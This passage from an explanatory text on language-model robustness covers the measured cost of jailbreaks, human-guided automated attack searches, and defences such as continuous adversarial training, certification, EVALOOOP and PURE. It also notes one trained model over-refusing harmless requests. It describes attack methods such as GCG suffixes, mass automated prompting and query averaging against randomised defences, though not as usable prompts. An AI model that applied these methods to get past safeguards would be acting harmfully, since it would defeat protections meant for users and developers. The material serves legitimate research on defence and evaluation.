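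The time an attack takes also depends on the request. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend more heavily than most subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the UK AI Security Institute's attack team, puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also says that models with downloadable weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute found big differences between developers too, even among very recent releases, so a different pair of systems could have shown almost no progress. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and robustness depended mainly on how much work a company had put into its safeguards.

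The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they involve different kinds of request.

The price of expert time is easier to estimate. *Render Before Reading* (2026) studied a defence that shows outside text to the model as an image. Seven specialists spent 144 hours on attacks for the study, at a cost of about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They submitted 2,894 injections, and 386 worked on at least one model, either as text or as an image. Each success took an average of 22 minutes and cost $52. At the same hourly rate, the seven hours in the institute's test would cost a little under $1,000, so an attack that takes 40 times as much effort can still be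 affordable for anyone who can find the right expert.

Researchers can also keep the same group of attackers and measure how often they succeed against different versions of a model. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers tried to make versions of GPT-5 Mini break instructions that should have taken priority over theirs. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% after training to resist such attacks, and 7.1% when the trained model also checked the output for violations. The workers averaged about 33 attempts per task against the original and more against the other two versions, so the fall in the success rate understates the improvement.

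The difficulty of an attack can also be measured in dollars. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts their cost above $14,200. That lower bound applies only to this method, and a skilled person who invents a new technique might spend much less.

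### People supply ideas and software tries the variants

The FAR.AI test also gives a rough idea of what expertise adds to a search. For each model, a program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and experts guided the composition of another 500. The random attacks yielded 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, and the expert-guided ones appear to have yielded 385 and 231. The expert-guided attacks therefore produced universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The press release doesn't report how long the experts worked or whether the dollar figures include their pay.

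The British institute's team divides the work in a similar way. The Star describes four experts who first asked a chatbot a forbidden question in various ways. When it kept refusing, they used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until one worked.

You and Lowd had proposed such a partnership for text classifiers in 2022. They argued that people have good intuition about language and poor intuition about neural networks, while automated attacks are often the reverse. Their interface offers four ways to attack a text:

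- In Auto mode, an algorithm makes the whole attack and the person only rates it.
- In Manual mode, the person edits the text and sees nothing but the classifier's prediction.
- In Select mode, the algorithm picks up to five key words and lists substitutes for each. The person chooses from the lists or types another word.
- In Saliency mode, the interface colours each word by its influence on the prediction and updates the colours as the person rewrites the text.

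In one of their examples, a positive review of a road-trip film mentions "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". An algorithm changed "Blue" to "disconsolate", which fooled the classifier but turned the brand name into nonsense. The algorithm had still found a good place to attack. When a person changed the phrase to "Pabst cheap beer", the classifier rated the review 83% likely to be negative, almost the same as for the algorithm's version. The original was an easy target because the classifier was only 62% sure it was positive.

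In the pilot, the two researchers, You and Lowd, made 532 examples themselves. Purely manual attacks had the lowest success rate, while software-assisted attacks succeeded nearly as often as automated ones. The researchers also found the two assisted modes easier than working unaided. Examples with a human contribution scored higher for grammar and plausibility than purely automatic ones. But the researchers rated their own work and knew how they had made each example, so the quality scores could easily be biased.

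They planned a proper study with about 54 native English speakers, in which three people would attack each text independently and outside raters would judge the results without knowing their source. They allowed an hour for the manual task and 90 minutes for each assisted one, so they may have expected the software to improve the examples more than to save time. Redwood, however, found that its suggestion tool, which resembles Select mode, cut the time per example by a third or more.

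## Can robustness be tested or improved without text attacks?

The attacks discussed so far, by people or programs, all produce a text that makes the model fail. Researchers have also tried to test or improve robustness without searching for such texts. They train models against small shifts in their embeddings, prove that no edit of a given kind can change a model's answer, or measure how consistent a model is when nobody attacks it. These methods can save a lot of computing and manual work, but only a proof can replace a text attack as a test, and it covers only edits specified in advance.

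### Training on shifted embeddings

Adversarial training needs new attacks as the model learns to resist the old ones. Redwood got them from hired writers and R2D2 from GCG. Continuous adversarial training uses vectors instead. Let e(x) be the embeddings of the tokens in a text x, θ the model's weights, and δ a list of small vectors, one for each token. Training tries to find

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(e(x) + δ), y)], with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

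The inner part looks for the most damaging shift, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. For each training text, the procedure is:

1. Start with small random shifts, or none.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss and move each δᵢ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Shorten any δᵢ that is longer than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then update the weights to lower the loss on the shifted embeddings.

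In the earlier example, the token has embedding (1, 2) and gradient (0.5, −1). If ε is 0.1, the most damaging shift is roughly (0.045, −0.089), which raises the loss by about 0.11. Unlike GCG, this method doesn't have to test hundreds of candidates at each step, because any nearby point is allowed.

Adversarial training takes much less time with shifted embeddings than with word-swapping attacks. Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on long film reviews in 79 minutes without adversarial training and 158 minutes with shifted embeddings. With word-swapping attacks in the training loop, fine-tuning took about 1,500 to 1,600 minutes.

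*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to five chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using ten gradient steps per example. If each step is one forward and one backward pass, that makes 20 passes. R2D2 needed 128.5 times as many, or about 2,570, even though it used shortcuts to avoid a full GCG run. Over the whole training process, R2D2 needed 299 times as many passes.

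Their method, CAT, looks for shifts that make the model more likely to give a reply it should refuse. It then trains the model to refuse despite the shift. It also trains on ordinary conversations, since a model can otherwise become safe by refusing everything. R2D2 partly had this problem, and often refused harmless requests worded like its training examples. Earlier tests had missed this because they used the chat format for safety questions but not for ordinary ones. Models trained with CAT refused far fewer harmless requests.

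A related method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the activations in the model's hidden layers instead of the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues report that Casper and colleagues found the method sometimes helped a text generator forget triggers planted in its training data.

### Do the shifts match any real text?

A shifted embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token (*MixAT*, 2025). Xhonneux and colleagues set the maximum shift (ε) at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, which is probably too small to reach another word's embedding. A model could therefore learn to resist shifts that no typed text can produce and still be fooled when a word is replaced with a synonym.

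The best reply is that the training has worked against real text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and report much better robustness to all three. In the best cases, no attack succeeded, but they tested only 40 prompts, so this result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. This evidence also comes from text attacks, so the method avoids them during training but still needs them for the final test.

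Training classifiers on shifted embeddings has produced conflicting results. Altinisik and colleagues found that it raised TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews from 82% to 88%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, found that it lowered the rate on the same dataset from 94% to 87%. Differences in the training settings may explain the conflict. Altinisik and colleagues limited the shifts to a length of 0.003, which may have been too small to teach the model much.

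Their study also included a cheap alternative that uses no attacks, which was to translate the training reviews into another language and back and add the results to the training data. These are the average success rates of four word-swapping attacks, where lower is better:

| Training | Long reviews | Short reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Shifted embeddings | 66.2% | 60.5% |
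| Word-swapping attacks | 49.2% to 59.5% | 56.1% to 57.2% |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% |

Back-translation beat every kind of adversarial training on long reviews and roughly matched the word-swapping attacks on short ones. It took 210 minutes on the long reviews, about a seventh of the time the word-swapping attacks took. Shifted embeddings had one advantage, slightly better accuracy on unaltered reviews.

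Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a mathematical reason to expect robustness to embedding changes to carry over to input changes. In their simplified model, an input is a list of numbers, x, and its embedding is W × x, where W is a matrix. The largest singular value of W, σ, is the most that W can stretch any input, so an input change of length r moves the embedding by at most σ × r. A model that resists every embedding change of length up to ε therefore also resists every input change of length up to ε/σ. For example, if ε = 0.1 and σ = 2, it resists input changes of length up to 0.05.

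Their full result is an upper limit on the error under attack, and this limit falls as the training radius ε grows. They prove it for linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model, on regression problems. The proof doesn't fully answer the objection, because inputs in this model can change by tiny amounts, whereas replacing a word is a discrete change. It did lead them to suggest penalising uneven singular values during training. In tests on six real models and six attacks, this gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness than CAT.

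*MixAT* is more cautious and trains on both altered prompts and shifted embeddings. This requires some of the work of writing adversarial texts, but it doesn't rely entirely on robustness transferring from embeddings to text.

### The same defences for search engines and reward models

Some language models produce scores instead of labels or replies. A retriever scores how well passages match a search query, and a reranker re-sorts the best matches. A reward model rates a chat model's replies during training. Researchers usually study attacks on each type of model separately. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained all three with the same set of defences and tested each defence against attacks it wasn't designed for.

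Success is easier to define for models that output scores than for models that output free text. An attack on a retriever succeeds if an edited irrelevant passage ranks first, so nobody has to judge a reply. The attack may still be invalid, because hundreds of edits might make the passage relevant.

Several of the defences train the model not to give an altered text x′ a higher score than the original x. If s is the score and w a chosen weight, the penalty is

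w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))².

With w = 1, a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 costs 0.25, while a fall costs nothing. Each x′ comes from a single round of edits instead of a long search, so the text attacks used in training are cheap. These are the attack success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Typos and simple word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
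|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Typos and simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on shifted embeddings made the model only slightly more robust to text attacks. Even training on simple typos protected better against gradient-guided swaps. The combined training gave the most robustness overall and barely changed the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

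Most of the success rates are high because the search tested 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues therefore also counted the edits an attack needed. After combined training, swaps suggested by a language model still worked 97% of the time, but they took 83 edits on average instead of 49. Retrievers improved less, and gradient-guided swaps succeeded against them every time, regardless of the training.

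The reward model also faces a kind of attack in normal use, because training a chat model for high scores favours replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter chat models using either ordinary or hardened reward models, then had another AI model compare the replies. It chose the replies from hardened training about 46% of the time and those from ordinary training 39% to 43% of the time, with the rest tied. This modest gain suggests that the defence helps with more than the attacks in the table.

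### Proving that no edit will work

A certificate is a proof that no edit from a specified set can change the model's answer. Certificates across a test set give an upper bound on how often such edits can change the answer, which attacks can't provide.

Interval bound propagation is one way to get a certificate. Altinisik and colleagues trace its use in language research to Jia and colleagues (2019) and others. The method starts with a list of allowed synonyms for each word and calculates the range of values each part of the embedding can take, then the range of possible outputs from each layer of the network. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no combination of allowed synonyms can change the answer.

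A toy classifier shows the idea. Suppose it gives each word a score, adds them up, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Three words in a review can change, and the scores of the others add up to zero:

| Original word | Allowed words and their scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| pleasure | pleasure 2.0, delight 1.8, treat 0.9 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| drags | drags −0.4, lags −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
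| watch | watch 0.3, see 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The total must lie between 0.5 and 1.9, so all 12 versions are positive. The same method would need only 20 ranges to cover the 7 × 10²⁰ versions of the twenty-word review. People or a dictionary still have to supply good synonyms. If somebody added "chore" with a score of −1.5, the lowest total would be −1.9, and the method could no longer certify that every version is positive. That would be the correct result, because "chore" reverses the opinion.

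In a real network, the ranges can be too wide. Suppose a word has two possible embeddings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer adds the two numbers. The answer is always 1, but each number ranges from 0 to 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2. Such errors can build up over many layers, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. Altinisik and colleagues add that the method is hard to use with pre-trained models because it requires changes to the model's structure.

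Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the model as a black box. The model labels many random variants of a text, and the most common label wins. The SAFER method makes the variants by swapping in random synonyms, but the arithmetic is simpler if the variants hide words. Suppose each variant of a 20-word review shows four random words and hides the rest. Each word then appears in 4/20, or 20%, of the possible variants, and changing it can affect only those. If 85% of all possible variants get the label "positive", at least 65% still will after any one-word change, so the majority label stays the same.

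For d changed words, the share of affected variants is

1 − C(20 − d, 4) / C(20, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Two changes can affect 37% of the variants, which could reduce the vote from 85% to 48%, so the certificate covers only one change. Three changes can affect 51%, and then even a unanimous vote isn't enough. A standard GCG suffix adds 20 tokens, far beyond such a guarantee.

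The vote share also has to be estimated accurately. If 870 of 1,000 sampled variants come out positive, the true share is at least about 85% with 95% confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and computing it takes about as many model runs as a TextFooler attack on a long film review. It covers only whether the label stays the same, even if a change to the text makes that label wrong. For example, the one-word certificate covers the change from "pleasure" to "chore", after which "positive" would be the wrong answer.

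Swapping in synonyms can leave accuracy almost unchanged, whereas hiding four fifths of a review would presumably reduce it a lot. When Wang and colleagues tested SAFER with BERT on sentences from film reviews, accuracy on unaltered text was 91.8%, compared with 92.1% without a defence. But under TextFooler, accuracy was 7.6%, hardly better than the undefended 6.3%. This doesn't necessarily contradict SAFER's guarantee, which covers only words on its own synonym lists. SAFER also took no longer to run than the undefended model, which is odd for a method based on voting and may mean that the test used very few variants.

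Certificates are still far from covering current chat models. Wang and colleagues warn that certification can take extensive computing and long verification times even for text classifiers. Smoothing can in principle run on a model of any size, and Xhonneux and colleagues mention a defence for chat models based on the idea. But free-text replies don't have a fixed set of labels to vote on, so another model would have to sort them into categories first. Testers don't need to run attacks within the certified set of edits, but they still need them for paraphrases, added text and any word missing from the lists.

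### Feeding a model its own output

Another way to test a model is to see whether its work survives repeated rewording by the same model. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EVALOOOP*, do this for programming:

1. The model writes a program from a description.
2. Automatic tests check the program.
3. If it passes, the same model describes the program in words.
4. That description becomes the next task, for up to ten loops.

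In one case, OpenAI's o3-mini had to check whether a list contained consecutive integers with no duplicates. By the fifth loop, its description no longer ruled out duplicates, and neither did its program. Fang and colleagues call the earlier and later descriptions equivalent, but the later one had lost the no-duplicates requirement. The error was in that description, which the program implemented correctly.

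They score each model by its Average Sustainable Loops (ASL):

ASL = Σ (nᵢ × i² × sᵢ) / (M × T).

Here nᵢ is the number of tasks that last exactly i loops, T is the total number of tasks, and M is the maximum number of loops, which is ten. The factor sᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the descriptions kept their meaning, partly according to another language model.

ASL gives more weight to tasks that last longer, so despite its name it isn't an average number of loops. If every task lasts five loops and s is 1, the score is 2.5. If half the tasks last ten loops and half last one, the average rises only to 5.5 loops, but the score roughly doubles to 5.05. The score also depends on how many tasks the model can solve initially. A model that solves 80% of them and never fails afterwards gets 8.

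Fang and colleagues tested 96 models, all older than today's leading ones. Accuracy fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points over ten loops. Claude Opus 4 scored highest (7.79), followed by Qwen3-235B (7.69). Qwen initially solved fewer tasks than o4-mini (78.9% compared with 81.8%) but kept about 97% of its maximum possible score, while o4-mini kept 89%.

Fang and colleagues present the loop as fairer than adversarial attacks, because different attacks favour different models. They rewrote the prompts for 13 models in three ways: all in capitals, with added labels such as "Task", and with wordy instructions. The labels reduced deepseek-coder-7b's accuracy from 64.6% to 1.1%, while wordy instructions barely affected it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B showed the opposite pattern. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the other models, and Fang and colleagues conclude that attacks are largely ineffective against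 modern models. That conclusion goes too far, because they tested three fixed rewrites, none adapted to a particular model.

Their results also show that the loop can't replace attacks, because a severe weakness may not show up in the loop score. Deepseek-coder-7b and Codestral-22B had almost identical loop scores, 5.42 and 5.44, but adding labels to the prompt cut Deepseek-coder-7b's accuracy to nearly zero and raised Codestral-22B's from 60.7% to 70.6%.

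The loop also depends on a prompt that somebody has to write to ask for a summary. Fang and colleagues tried five other versions of the prompt and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the original ranking and the models' average rank across the five. Individual scores were less stable. OpenCoder-8B's fell from 6.49 to 2.91 with one version, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 2.64 to 5.19 with another.

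EVALOOOP needs no attacker or new handwritten examples, but it needs a reliable check at every loop. Automatic tests can provide that check for code, but nothing equivalent exists for film reviews.

### Removing the dominant direction

PURE, a method introduced by Wang, Xiao and colleagues in 2025, improves robustness by changing how a model represents a sentence. It works on the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the tokens. These vectors often share a dominant direction, which common words tend to follow. Wang and colleagues suspect that attackers can exploit this predictable pattern.

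Let X be a table with one token vector per row, and v₁ the direction in which the vectors are largest overall, called the first principal component. PURE replaces X with

X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ,

which removes the part of every vector that lies along v₁. If a sentence had two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the dominant direction would be (1, 0), and the vectors would become (0, 1) and (0, −1). A further step, which lets the tokens influence one another, combines the results into one vector for the sentence. Developers then fine-tune the model as usual, without any adversarial examples.

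The study compared PURE with nine other defences. These are some of BERT's accuracies on sentences from film reviews, with training times measured on another dataset:

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% | 1.0 |
| Shifted embeddings | 91.2% | 12.6% | 36.6% | 22.3% | 3.3 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.3% | 18.1% | 42.4% | 22.2% | 1.1 |
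| PURE | 90.9% | 30.4% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 1.2 |

TextBugger mixes typos with word swaps, and PWWS swaps words according to their importance. PURE gave the best protection against both of these attacks and TextFooler, but it increased training time by about a fifth and slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered text. It also did better than adding up to four adversarial examples per training sentence, where the last additions brought little further benefit. Even with PURE, TextFooler succeeded on two thirds of the sentences that the model had classified correctly.

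Removing the dominant direction explains only part of the gain. On its own, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 10.3%, while the new way of combining tokens raised it to 16.1%. The two worked much better together. On a small version of Qwen2.5, a more recent kind of model, the standard method raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1% and didn't help against the other two attacks. Removing three directions helped more, but removing five cut accuracy on unaltered text to 87.6%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether PURE would work on larger ones.

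Randomness may also make PURE look stronger than it is. To save time, PURE estimates the dominant direction with a partly random calculation. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5%, and on a paraphrase task it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%. Wang and colleagues speculate that unpredictable results make attacks harder to craft. If so, an attacker could repeat each query and average the answers, much as the search against Jev repeated queries to confirm a flip. The three attacks ran with their default settings, so PURE still needs to be tested against an attacker who adapts to it.
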